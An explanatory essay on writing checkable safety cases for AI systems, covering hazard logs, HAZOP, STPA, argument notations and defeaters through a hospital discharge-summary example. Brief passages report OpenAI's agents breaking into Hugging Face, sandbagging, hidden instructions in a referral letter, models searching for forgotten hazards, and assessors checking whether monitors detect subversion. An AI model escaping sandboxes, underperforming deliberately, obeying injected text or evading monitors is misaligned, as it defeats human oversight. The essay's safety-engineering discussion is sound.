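# What makes a safety case for an AI system specific enough to be checked

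## What is a safety case, and what does it mean to check one?

A safety case is a document that argues, step by step and from evidence, that a system is safe enough for one particular use in one particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and military equipment have written them for decades, and developers of AI systems have lately taken up the practice. Whether anyone besides the author can check such a document depends a great deal on how the author wrote its individual sentences. Take an imaginary hospital that uses a language model to draft discharge summaries, the letters from which a patient's own doctor learns what happened on the ward and which drugs to continue. Its safety case might contain this sentence:

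> Clinicians review the output.

Or it might contain this one:

> Before a summary leaves the hospital, a doctor who treated the patient checks every drug and dose in it against the ward's drug chart and signs the summary. In a trial with 200 summaries, each containing one planted dosing error, doctors corrected at least 190 of the errors.

The first sentence is probably true, but it would stay true if one clinician opened one summary in fifty, or if every clinician opened every summary and closed it after four seconds. The second sentence can be shown to be false in at least two ways. An auditor can search a week's outgoing letters for one without a signature, and a researcher can repeat the trial and count the misses. It specifies who does the reviewing, when, against what, and how many misses would be too many. The sentence could still be false, and 190 out of 200 may not be good enough,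 since the acceptable number of missed dosing errors may well be zero. But the stated number gives a reader something specific to dispute with the hospital.

### The basic terms

AI researchers usually quote the definition of a safety case from Defence Standard 00-56, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), a purchasing standard of the British Ministry of Defence. Contractors must produce a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for one application in one operating environment. The ministry has since replaced the 2007 issue but still uses the definition in *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a chapter of ASEMS, its online manual for project teams.

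A safety case covers a specific application and environment. A case for using a model to draft summaries on a surgical ward does not show that the same model is safe for answering patients' questions at home. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) call this part the scope, and they list it with objectives, arguments and evidence as the four components of any safety case. They also insist that the argument must be about an outcome, namely that the system is safe enough, so even a long list of good practices that the developer followed is not a safety case.

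The Ministry of Defence defines a system as safe when someone has demonstrated that its risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The system must also meet any fixed safety rules that apply to it. Because the definition requires demonstration, a system without a documented argument does not yet count as safe, even if it never hurts anybody. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, advises against using "safe" as an adjective where it adds no information, and prefers "slip resistant floor-covering" to "safe floor-covering". This is good advice, because someone can measure slip resistance.

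The same guide gives the standard definitions of most of the other terms. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. That definition is too broad to be much use alone, since it covers any language model that writes about medicines. ISO/IEC therefore also define a hazardous situation, in which people or property are exposed to the hazard. A useful entry in a safety case gives both, and "hazard" in this fuller sense means the source of harm plus the situation in which it could do harm. For example, the model writes a tenfold overdose of a blood thinner into a summary, and the patient's doctor prescribes from it.

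Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A mitigation, which ISO/IEC call a risk reduction measure, is a design feature, safeguard or procedure meant to make a hazard less likely or less harmful. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the mitigations are in place and that a named person accepts. In the hospital, it includes the risk that doctors sign overdoses without noticing. Engineers keep a running record, called the hazard log, of the hazards and their mitigations, owners and current status. A claim is a statement in the safety case that can be true or false, and evidence is the material cited to support it, such as test results, analyses, field data and records.

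The Ministry of Defence and ISO/IEC rank mitigations in much the same order. Designers should remove the hazard if they can, build engineered protection if they cannot, and rely on people's behaviour last. ISO/IEC bases this order on experience that even good guards fail or people defeat them, and that users do not always follow instructions. Review by clinicians relies on people's behaviour, so it ranks last. The ministry also requires that the quantity and quality of evidence for a measure match the risk reduction the contractor expects from it. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the model's mistakes therefore needs more evidence about their review than about almost anything else in the document, and the statement "Clinicians review the output" provides none.

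### Where safety cases came from

Safety cases developed in British heavy industry, and accidents did much to spread them. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, a 1957 fire at Windscale, a plutonium production site, led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, in the nuclear industry. Nuclear sites still hold their licences under a later Nuclear Installations Act from that year. The present regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets licence conditions that require holders to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to reassess it periodically.

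Safety cases spread to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, which killed 167 people and destroyed a major North Sea platform, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Lord Cullen led the inquiry and made 106 recommendations. The central one, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*, was that operators should submit a safety case for every installation to HSE for approval. The government accepted all the recommendations, and in 1996 a minister told Parliament that the new regime was in place (Hansard, 1996).

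Cullen also wanted the law to set goals rather than prescribe measures. Under prescriptive regulation, the authority sets a requirement that can be checked directly, such as that a wall between the wells and the living quarters must withstand fire for two hours. An inspector can have the wall tested and needs no argument from the operator. The weakness, according to Offshore Engineer, is that an operator can follow the letter of the rule and do nothing more. Under goal-setting regulation, the operator must achieve a result, such as a risk of fire as low as reasonably practicable, but can choose how to achieve it.

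An inspector cannot check a platform directly against a goal like that. The law therefore requires the operator to write a safety case explaining how this platform, with these wells and this crew, meets the goal. A regulator that sets goals needs safety cases more than one that prescribes rules, because without them it has very little to inspect. It also needs the operator's statements to be about as definite as the rules they replaced. If the operator writes only that it manages fire risk appropriately, it has answered the goal with another goal. Nobody has then written a specific statement at any level, and the regulator is worse off than it was under the two-hour wall rule.

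Real regimes mix the two approaches. In the ASEMS chapter, the Ministry of Defence reminds its project teams that legislation contains both absolute and risk-based requirements, and that the safety case has to cover both. There is little evidence on whether such regimes prevent accidents. Offshore Engineer reports a survey in which 76% of respondents thought goal-setting regulation was the most effective kind for safety performance, but the survey measured opinion. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, and that critics say safety cases give false assurance.

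### Three ways to check one

A checker can confirm that a safety case is complete, judge whether its reasoning holds, or test whether its claims are true. These checks need different amounts of detail, and a safety case can pass any one of them and fail the other two.

Checking for completeness means comparing the document with a list. The Ministry of Defence gives its contractors several such lists. For example, they must keep a table of the clauses they have and have not complied with, and records that trace each hazard to the safety requirements that address it. The checker looks for headings, filled-in entries and cross-references that work, and doesn't need to know any medicine to do so. The mitigation "Clinicians review the output" passes because the overdose hazard has a row in the log and the row has a mitigation in it.

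Judging the reasoning means asking whether the system would be safe enough if every claim in the document were true. A reviewer can do this at a desk without touching the system, but needs much more on the page. The ministry requires contractors to record all the assumptions, data, judgements and calculations behind a risk estimate, so that others can review the estimate and reconstruct it. How much detail is enough depends on the kind of argument, and ASEMS ranks three kinds by how much trust they deserve:

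- In a deductive argument the evidence already contains the conclusion. The model has no connection to the pharmacy's ordering system, so it cannot place an order. The reviewer needs an accurate description of the connections.
- An inductive argument goes beyond the evidence. Doctors corrected 190 of 200 planted errors, so they will catch about 95% of real ones. Now the reviewer needs to know whether the doctors knew about the trial, whether the planted errors resembled the model's own, and whether the trial ran on a quiet afternoon.
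- A judgmental argument rests on an expert's word or on custom. The reviewer needs to know who the expert is and what the opinion is based on.

An argument can be bad even when its claims are true. For example, the ward's drug chart might be out of date for patients who moved wards that morning. Every doctor could then compare every dose with the chart, as the hospital claims, and still sign off on wrong doses. A careful reader could find that fault in the detailed sentence because it mentions the chart. The vague sentence implies nothing about whether overdoses will happen.

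To test whether a claim is true, the checker has to go beyond reading the safety case and use logs, repeat trials and field data. This check also requires the most from the author, who has to state which cases the claim covers, how to measure the result and what result would count against it. The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to collect data from the system in use, investigate wherever the data may refute the safety case, and take remedial action if they do. The ASEMS chapter states more bluntly that people should challenge the evidence and arguments throughout the system's life "in an attempt to refute them". If they succeed, the project may have to take the system out of service. People can only try to refute a claim if some observation would contradict it.

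An objective can be stated as an exact number and still be impossible to test. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a probability of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. At that rate, a tester would wait ten million years, on average, to see one such event, so no trial will show whether a system meets the objective. The reviewer can only judge the reasoning that leads up to the objective and test the lower-level claims that support it. In the sketch, these are claims that the model cannot do certain dangerous things, which an evaluator can try to make it do.

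Signing a safety case report does not require testing any of its claims, though a signature is easily mistaken for one of these checks. ASEMS distinguishes three kinds of signature. Signatories who agree a report confirm that it fairly represents the situation as far as they know. Those who endorse it assert that it meets policy, procedures and good practice, which is close to a completeness check with some judgement of quality added. Those who authorise it release it and accept responsibility, which means accepting the risk. The report they sign is a summary of the argument and evidence at one moment. The ministry recognises that readers need different levels of detail. The person who approves the report gets a concise summary, while a regulator needs considerably more technical detail, with references to the underlying documents. Someone who has only the summary can judge the outline of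 the reasoning but cannot test much of it.

### How the idea reached AI

Two papers from 2024 brought safety cases into the discussion of advanced AI. Clymer and colleagues defined a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular deployment. Buhl and colleagues then described what one might look like for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. Both papers justified adopting safety cases by pointing to industries that already used them.

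In the same year, the UK government's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, started a research programme, described in *Safety cases at AISI*. The institute planned to write "sketches", partial safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed. It wanted the sketches to be detailed even where that meant guessing, because it thought holes were easier to find in a detailed sketch than in a high-level argument. Its example was an argument that relies on the failure of a red team, a group whose job is to break the safeguards. How strongly such a failure supports the argument depends on what the team could try, for instance whether its members could keep refining their attacks on the model after each attempt. The institute accepted the drawback that a sketch full of guessed details fits fewer systems.

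In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a later post for the institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote that nobody can yet produce full and correct safety cases for frontier systems. One of the open problems they listed was how to specify the top-level claim, which states what the safety case is supposed to show.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering and law at York, think that AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. In the older industries, engineers start the safety case during design and maintain it until they scrap the system. The AI versions, they argue, mostly justify a release on the grounds that the developer found no problems at the time. Their criticism is about safety, but it also matters for checking, because a checker who receives only release-day test results has no record of the hazards the developer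 considered earlier or what became of them.

Developers have begun to adopt the term. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Seven weeks later, the company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced them.

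## How finely must the hazards be divided?

Even a precise mitigation is hard to judge if the hazard beside it in the log is just "bias". In the hospital that drafts discharge summaries with a language model, bias could mean that the model describes the same pain in milder words when the patient is a woman, or that it leaves out follow-up appointments more often for patients who spoke through an interpreter, because their notes are shorter. The hospital could test for the first problem by running the model on pairs of notes that differ only in the patient's sex. It could fix the second by having the booking system insert the appointments. Neither measure addresses the other problem. If the log has a single row for "bias", the hospital could enter either measure, or a training course for staff, and a reader would have no grounds to call the entry wrong.

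"Misuse" is also too broad. It covers both a nurse who looks up a neighbour's summary and a stranger who hides an instruction to the model in a referral letter. Access logs may reveal the nurse's lookup, but they won't reveal the hidden instruction, because the letter arrives by the normal route.

Broad categories help with setting priorities. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated the severity of various risks and ranked dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponization highest. A government may want such a ranking when deciding where to spend money, but "competitive dynamics" is too broad a category for anyone to install a safeguard against it. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, reported from a meeting on risk tiers that modelling a risk helps to show how a mitigation reduces it, for example whether it makes the harm less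 likely or less severe. Nobody can determine this for "weaponization" as a whole.

### When to stop dividing

A workable rule is to keep dividing a hazard until each part is covered by one mitigation, or one named set of mitigations, whose failure someone could observe.

Suppose the hospital's log contains the hazard "the model gets the medication wrong", and the mitigation is that the doctor checks the summary against the ward's drug chart. That should catch a tenfold overdose. But a doctor who works down the summary line by line will miss a drug that the model left out. To catch the omission, the doctor has to go through the chart and check that each drug appears in the summary. The hospital's trial provides no evidence about omissions, since all the planted errors were wrong doses. Wrong doses and missing drugs are therefore two hazards, and each needs its own check and its own trial.

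Overdoses of a blood thinner and overdoses of insulin can share a row as long as the same check catches both about equally well. If a trial showed doctors missing twice as many insulin errors as blood thinner errors, the hospital should give each its own row.

The rule allows a set of mitigations because a single safeguard can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely only on sandboxing, which confines a model to an isolated computing environment. For training, it now combines sandboxes with virtual machines and a network cut off from the internet, and it has its own models try to break out. A log entry that lists those layers satisfies the rule, but one that says only "defence in depth" does not, because a reader can't tell which layer to test.

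An author can also divide too far. Imagine that the hospital's log has grown to 100 rows, three of which read as follows:

- The model writes a wrong dose. Mitigation: a doctor checks the summary against the chart.
- Doctors are too busy to check every line. Mitigation: the software highlights in green each dose that agrees with the chart.
- The chart and the summary use different names for the same drug. Mitigation: the language model matches the names before the software compares the doses.

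Each entry is sensible, but together they create a hazard that has no row, because the model helps decide which of its own doses turn green and a busy doctor skips the green lines. A hundred rows make 4,950 pairs, and no review meeting will go through them all. Finer division makes this worse, because the three pieces may end up with three different owners. So the author needs a picture of how the parts connect as well as a list. Safety engineers have one method, HAZOP, that is good at producing the list, and another, STPA, that starts from the picture.

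### HAZOP

Engineers in the process industries have used the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, since the 1970s. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes the theory behind it, that dangerous events come from deviations from what the designers or operators intended. A team from several disciplines uses a fixed list of guide words to look for those deviations.

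The team first splits the system into parts. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), a version for systems with machine-learned components, each part is a function that the system performs. In the hospital, one function might be "send the draft summary to a doctor who treated the patient". The team then picks out the attributes of that function that could vary, such as the draft's content, its recipient and its time of arrival, and combines each with the guide words. Every guide word has a set meaning. "No", for instance, means the complete negation of the intention. For each combination that makes sense, the team asks what could cause the deviation, what harm could follow and what would prevent it. Part of the result might look like this:

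| Guide word | Deviation | Mitigation that would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| No | No doctor receives the draft, and the letter goes out unreviewed | The mail system refuses letters without a signature |
| More | The draft includes a drug from another patient's notes | The doctor checks each drug in the draft against the chart |
| Part of | The draft omits a drug that the patient should keep taking | The doctor ticks off each drug on the chart |
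| Late | The draft arrives after the patient's own doctor has renewed an old prescription | The ward phones through any change on the day of discharge |
| Other than | The draft goes to a doctor who never treated the patient | The software takes the recipient from the ward's staffing record |

Using the guide word "part of", the team would consider the missing drug, which the hospital's original check would not have caught. The method also lets a checker count the team's entries. Twelve functions with one attribute each and five guide words make sixty cells, and the team should have filled each cell or struck it out with a reason.

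HAZOP depends heavily on the team. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) warns that HAZOP's results are questionable when the boundary of the study is vague or when there are too many or too few guide words. Analysts have no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field, and the number of combinations explodes if they go into too much detail.

HAZOP is also hard to apply to AI because it looks for deviations from what a system is intended to do. That intention is clear for delivering a letter. But when somebody asks a general-purpose chatbot for advice about a divorce, nobody has written down what the right answer would be, so "more" and "less" have little to modify. Partly for this reason, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) left HAZOP out of their analysis of how AI companies use their own coding agents, in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches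 to Loss of Control Risk*. They also say that the method does not suit a system in which something may be working against the controls.

### STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) grew out of an accident model by the engineer Nancy Leveson. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises the model as saying that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, even though each component may be working. The green highlighting is an example, because nothing in it is broken.

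Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out four stages:

1. Analysts list the losses that stakeholders refuse to accept, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard in STPA is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are at their worst. The analysts turn each hazard round to get a constraint, a statement of what the system must never do or become.
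2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.
3. For every command, they ask whether a hazard could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time. Each "yes" is an unsafe control action.
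4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain how a controller could come to act in that way.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* gives the example of a tool that uses a language model to carry out hazard analyses and then emails a report. Its controllers include the model, validators that check the model's output, an export gate that releases reports, and an on-call engineer. One unsafe control action is that the tool emails a report while validation errors are unresolved. The matching constraint is that the tool must not email a report until those errors are resolved.

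In the fourth stage, an analyst would ask how that could happen. Perhaps the validators finish after the gate checks for errors, or the engineer overrode a false alarm last week and the override is still in force. Every component could be working correctly in both scenarios, so a search for broken parts would probably miss them. The hazard is now also narrow enough that anyone with access to the sent mail could test it by searching for a report that went out with errors still open.

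STPA hazards start out much broader than that. One hazard in Carlucci and colleagues' analysis, that the safeguards do not match the deployed model's capabilities or autonomy, would fail the dividing rule. The unsafe control actions usually come much closer to passing it, and they belong in the hazard log. Analysts take these actions from a single diagram and record which hazards each one leads to, so they can keep a long list without losing the connections between its entries.

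There is only a little evidence that this extra work is worthwhile. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made in hindsight and concerns the reliability of a service. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* reports a more direct test of specificity. Principles written specifically for the tool being tested raised its mean safety score by about 80% on adversarial tests that were not used in writing them, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. The result is encouraging, but the team was testing its own tool.

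### Threat models

Developers of frontier models usually begin instead with threat models, which describe who or what could cause a particular harm and through which steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps such steps for six risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. Some analysts also give each step a probability and combine these into an overall estimate. According to Carlucci and colleagues, this has been feasible for cyberattacks, where analysts have a standard catalogue of attack techniques and decades of records. For loss of control, they write, there is no established breakdown into steps and no past catastrophe to count, and tests of what models tend to do are too immature to supply these probabilities.

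Threat models work well for an intelligent opponent and show at which step a mitigation would stop the harm, but they start from a harm somebody already had in mind. A team using HAZOP or STPA has to go through every function or command, including the dull ones, so it can catch hazards such as a report emailed with open errors, which is unlikely to occur to anyone imagining a catastrophe. Mylius found that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, exercises with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for finding hazards. He would keep the threat models and use them to supply the hazards for the first stage of STPA. This seems sensible, though any harm missing from the threat models may also be missing from the STPA.

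Some listed hazards do not yet have a threat model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) names five research areas for which the company was still developing threat models, including long-range autonomy and sandbagging (a model's deliberate underperformance). Until it has a threat model, "long-range autonomy" is about as hard to match to a mitigation as "misuse".

### Three methods applied to a generic AI developer

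Carlucci and colleagues applied established safety methods to a hypothetical frontier AI developer, which they constructed from real developers' public documents, legislation and published research. Its staff use an AI agent to write code, and the researchers assumed that the company already had reasonable safeguards, such as access controls, monitoring and human review of code.

They applied STPA and two other methods. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is used to find how ordinary variation in several tasks can add up to harm when nothing has failed. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is for systems that exist mainly as a description. For STECA, the researchers described how the generic developer governs its models, based on published safety frameworks, regulations and similar material. They first derived the control structure from this description. Where the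 sources did not name a controller or a feedback channel, they recorded the absence instead of guessing. They then compared the resulting requirements with other evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown, and turned each unknown into a specific request for disclosure.

The first pass produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Four duties had no publicly named owner:

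- keeping the access policy up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model
- reporting incidents

Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* notes that SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, requires the risk assessments and quarterly summaries. The researchers also found a named role that could approve temporary deployment before an audit, but none that could withdraw it.

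They claim only that outsiders cannot find out who owns these duties, not that nobody inside the companies does. If a safety case lists "the company can pause the model" as a mitigation and outsiders don't know who makes that decision, they cannot tell whether a pause was forgotten or was considered and rejected. The STPA and FRAM analyses added that oversight can weaken through delays and gradual drift even while the safeguards remain in place.

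This analysis relies on published descriptions, and the researchers have not confirmed that any of the hazards occur in practice. They did not rank the hazards because the public record has no data on their frequency or consequences. They used language models to generate many of the candidate scenarios, and they note that this does not guarantee full coverage. They also say that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw a different control structure and identify different hazards.

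### Can anyone show that no hazard is missing?

If two competent teams can produce different lists of hazards, at least one list is probably incomplete. No amount of evidence could establish that a team has identified every hazard, though a single counterexample would refute the claim. An author can support a narrower claim by stating which functions the team examined, which guide words it used, who took part, and what it struck out and why. A reviewer can check all of that, but it shows only that the team completed the procedure. A HAZOP table with every cell filled will still lack the hazards of a function that nobody listed, and an STPA diagram may omit a ward clerk who copies summaries into a second system. Even deciding where the system ends is difficult for a general-purpose model, because users keep finding new tasks for it. Mylius writes that high assurance is impossible without a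 systematic method, which is probably right, but such a method is clearly not enough to ensure it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, commented on the guideline on the completeness of residual risks in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026). He wrote only, "I continue to worry about the enumeration pattern." He probably means that a developer who lists the ways training could go wrong, and deals with each, has shown nothing about the ways that are not on the list. Bridge engineers can also forget a load case, but a capable model pursuing a goal, unlike the wind, might search for what was forgotten. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that FRAM has this limit too, because it assumes that people and systems are doing their best and are not working against the controls. Mowshowitz still wants OpenAI to follow its guidelines, but he doubts that they would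 add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

A hazard can also be missing because someone took it off the list. Andrew Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, calls such hazards orphan risks. His main example is persuasion, which OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked in December 2023 alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, rating each from low to critical. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, when it began requiring tracked risks to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Much of what the category had covered returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published to show how it meets new legal requirements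 in California and the European Union. Maynard attributes the return to regulators, and sees little evidence that the danger itself had suddenly grown.

Maynard compared documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and concluded that four filters determine which risks remain in frameworks that companies write for themselves: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, it announced the change and said it would rely on its usage rules and misuse investigations instead. Outsiders could find the exclusion and the reason for it, but Maynard notes that they could no longer find a threshold for persuasion or a commitment to act.

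His point about measurability is also an objection to the dividing rule, because an author who must describe an observable failure for every entry will be tempted to drop the hazards that nobody knows how to measure. But the rule only determines when to stop dividing. A hazard that is hard to divide, such as a slow change in what millions of people believe, should stay in the log, with a note that no one has a testable mitigation for it and the name of the person who accepts the risk.

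Safety engineers have several partial remedies for the completeness problem. One is to use more than one method, since different methods miss different things. STECA, STPA and FRAM turned up different kinds of problem, and Carlucci and colleagues suggest running them in that order. But the same four people applied all three to much the same public documents, so all three could easily have missed whatever those documents left out.

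Another reply is to learn from incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It says that better results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in actual use. This is a good way to repair a list of hazards if people can survive the first incident, but it can't help with a catastrophe that has never happened.

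The remaining reply is to rely on outside review. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and said their work complements its safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), praised the choice of assessors but objected that they would not get the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion. This list could also be incomplete, and reviewers who may judge only the claims they are given have no way to report that another is missing, even if they find that one is false. Apollo has at least arranged to publish the questions it could not assess.

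## How does the argument tie a hazard to a mitigation and to evidence?

The hospital's hazard log now has a row for wrong doses, with the doctor's check as the mitigation and the trial with planted errors as the evidence. The row doesn't show how the trial relates to the hazard. In a safety case, the author has to write that connection down in the argument. Safety engineers usually draw it as a diagram.

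### Two notations

According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), safety cases first included explicit arguments in the 1970s, and engineers began to organise these arguments around claims in the 1990s. The two main notations date from that decade and arrange the argument as a tree, with the most general claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) calls a claim a goal. A strategy states how the author divides a goal into smaller goals, and a solution is a reference to evidence. Three further kinds of box hold context, assumptions and justifications. GSN is common in high-risk industries, and Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in it. In words, the hospital's argument might look like this:

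- Goal 1: Doctors correct at least nine in ten of the model's wrong doses before the summaries leave the hospital.
- Context: The surgical ward, the current version of the model and the ward's drug charts.
- Assumption: The drug charts are correct.
- Strategy: Treat separately whether doctors make the check and how well the check works.
- Goal 2: A doctor checks every dose in every summary. Solution: the mail log for March, in which every summary carries a signature.
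- Goal 3: A doctor who checks a summary corrects at least nine in ten wrong doses. Solution: the report of the trial.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has only the three elements in its name, though authors often add side claims, which state what else must be true for a step to work. The same argument in CAE would be:

- Claim: Doctors correct at least nine in ten of the model's wrong doses before the summaries leave the hospital.
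- Argument: This follows if a doctor checks every dose and if a doctor who checks corrects at least nine in ten wrong ones. Side claim: the drug charts are correct.
- Claim: A doctor checks every dose in every summary. Argument: a doctor who signs a summary has checked every dose in it. Evidence: the mail log for March.
- Claim: A doctor who checks a summary corrects at least nine in ten wrong doses. Argument: doctors are as careful on an ordinary day as in the trial, and the model's errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones. Evidence: the report of the trial.

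Both versions contain the same claims and evidence, but the second also states the assumption that "a doctor who signs a summary has checked every dose in it". A reader will probably question this, because people sometimes sign forms in a hurry. The first version can leave the same assumption unstated because GSN allows a solution to be attached directly to a goal. An author could state the assumption in a justification box, but the tree looks complete without one.

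### The warrant

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the missing sentence the warrant. In the model of argument that he published in 1958, a speaker supports a claim with data, and the warrant is the statement that entitles the speaker to move from one to the other. A warrant may need backing. The claim may need a qualifier, such as "probably", and there may be conditions, which Toulmin called rebuttals, under which the step fails. The hospital's trial fits the model as follows:

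- Data: Doctors corrected 190 of 200 planted errors.
- Claim: Doctors on the ward will probably correct at least nine in ten of the model's errors.
- Warrant: Doctors correct the model's errors on ordinary days about as often as they correct planted errors in a trial.
- Backing: The researchers copied the planted errors from mistakes the model had made, and slipped them into normal shifts.
- Rebuttal: The doctors may have come to trust the model since the trial and now check less carefully.

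A critic who accepts the trial's result can reject the claim only by attacking the warrant, which is the reasoning that connects the result to the claim. If the hospital has not written the warrant down, the critic has to guess it, and the hospital can always reply that it meant something else.

Authors leave out warrants more easily than anything else in a safety case. Someone checking for completeness will notice an empty mitigation field or a missing test report, but a line between two boxes looks the same with or without a reason behind it. The author may also think the reason for choosing a test is too obvious to write down. Bloomfield and Rushby note that in some early readings of these diagrams, the lines showed only the document's layout and did not mean that the lower boxes implied the upper one. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024)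 is stricter and treats the validity of a conclusion as undefined until the author states a justification for the step.

In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed putting such reasons in a second document in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*. The safety argument would explain how the design controls the hazards, and the confidence argument would explain why anyone should trust the safety argument's structure and evidence. They thought authors had been mixing the two, which made arguments unclear and added superfluous material. For the hospital, the safety argument would cite the trial, and the confidence argument would discuss how the researchers chose the errors and whether the doctors knew about them. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* reports that the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, recommends a separate confidence argument.

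*Modular Assurance* argues that a separate confidence argument is unnecessary once every step of the safety argument has its justification. Either approach can work, but if the two arguments are separate, someone who receives only the safety argument won't see the doubts about it. A one-sentence justification at each step, with a reference to the longer discussion, would avoid this with little extra work.

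### Defeaters

Once a warrant is written down, people can look for reasons it might fail. Safety engineers call such a reason a defeater, and also use the word for reasons to doubt claims and evidence. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein used defeaters to judge how much confidence an argument deserves. Goodenough's later slides, *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (2015), define confidence as the absence of doubt, so it grows as the author eliminates reasons for doubt. On this view, a second trial with the same flaw as the first adds almost no confidence, however many summaries it includes.

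Eliminative argumentation, the method that grew from this idea, has three kinds of defeater, which *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) defines by their targets:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim is false. An audit finds that the model wrote 100 wrong doses in March and that 30 were still in the letters that went out.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The researchers counted an error as corrected whenever the doctor changed the dose, even if the new dose was also wrong.
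- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference. Every planted error was a tenfold overdose, but the model mostly writes doses that are slightly too high.

The three kinds of doubt call for different repairs. After the audit, the hospital must withdraw the claim or improve the check. The scoring mistake may require only a recount. The unrepresentative errors require a new trial, even though everything in the old trial's report is true. Each reply can have defeaters of its own, so the author continues until no one has a specific reason for doubt. Even a mathematical proof does not end the process, because it is about a model of the system and the model may be wrong. The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) therefore applies the same three kinds of doubt to arguments that contain proofs.

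Bloomfield and Rushby make the search for defeaters part of their Assurance 2.0 framework. They compare the search to hazard analysis and want authors to record each defeater with its answer, much as engineers log hazards. Authors have finished when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion, though they can leave doubts that they have examined and consciously accepted. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this rule to frontier models and treats a safety case as incomplete until its authors have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

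An example from the nuclear industry in Bloomfield and Rushby shows how this search makes a claim more specific. An analyst wants to use a report of random tests to argue that a system seldom fails when called on. The first draft goes straight from the report to the claim about reliability. The analyst then splits this step in two. The report supports the claim that the system passed N tests, and a statistical theory leads from N passes to reliability, with a side claim that the theory applies here. Next, the analyst asks whether an unreliable system could also have passed N tests. It could, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored. The analyst therefore changes the claim about the tests to "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures".

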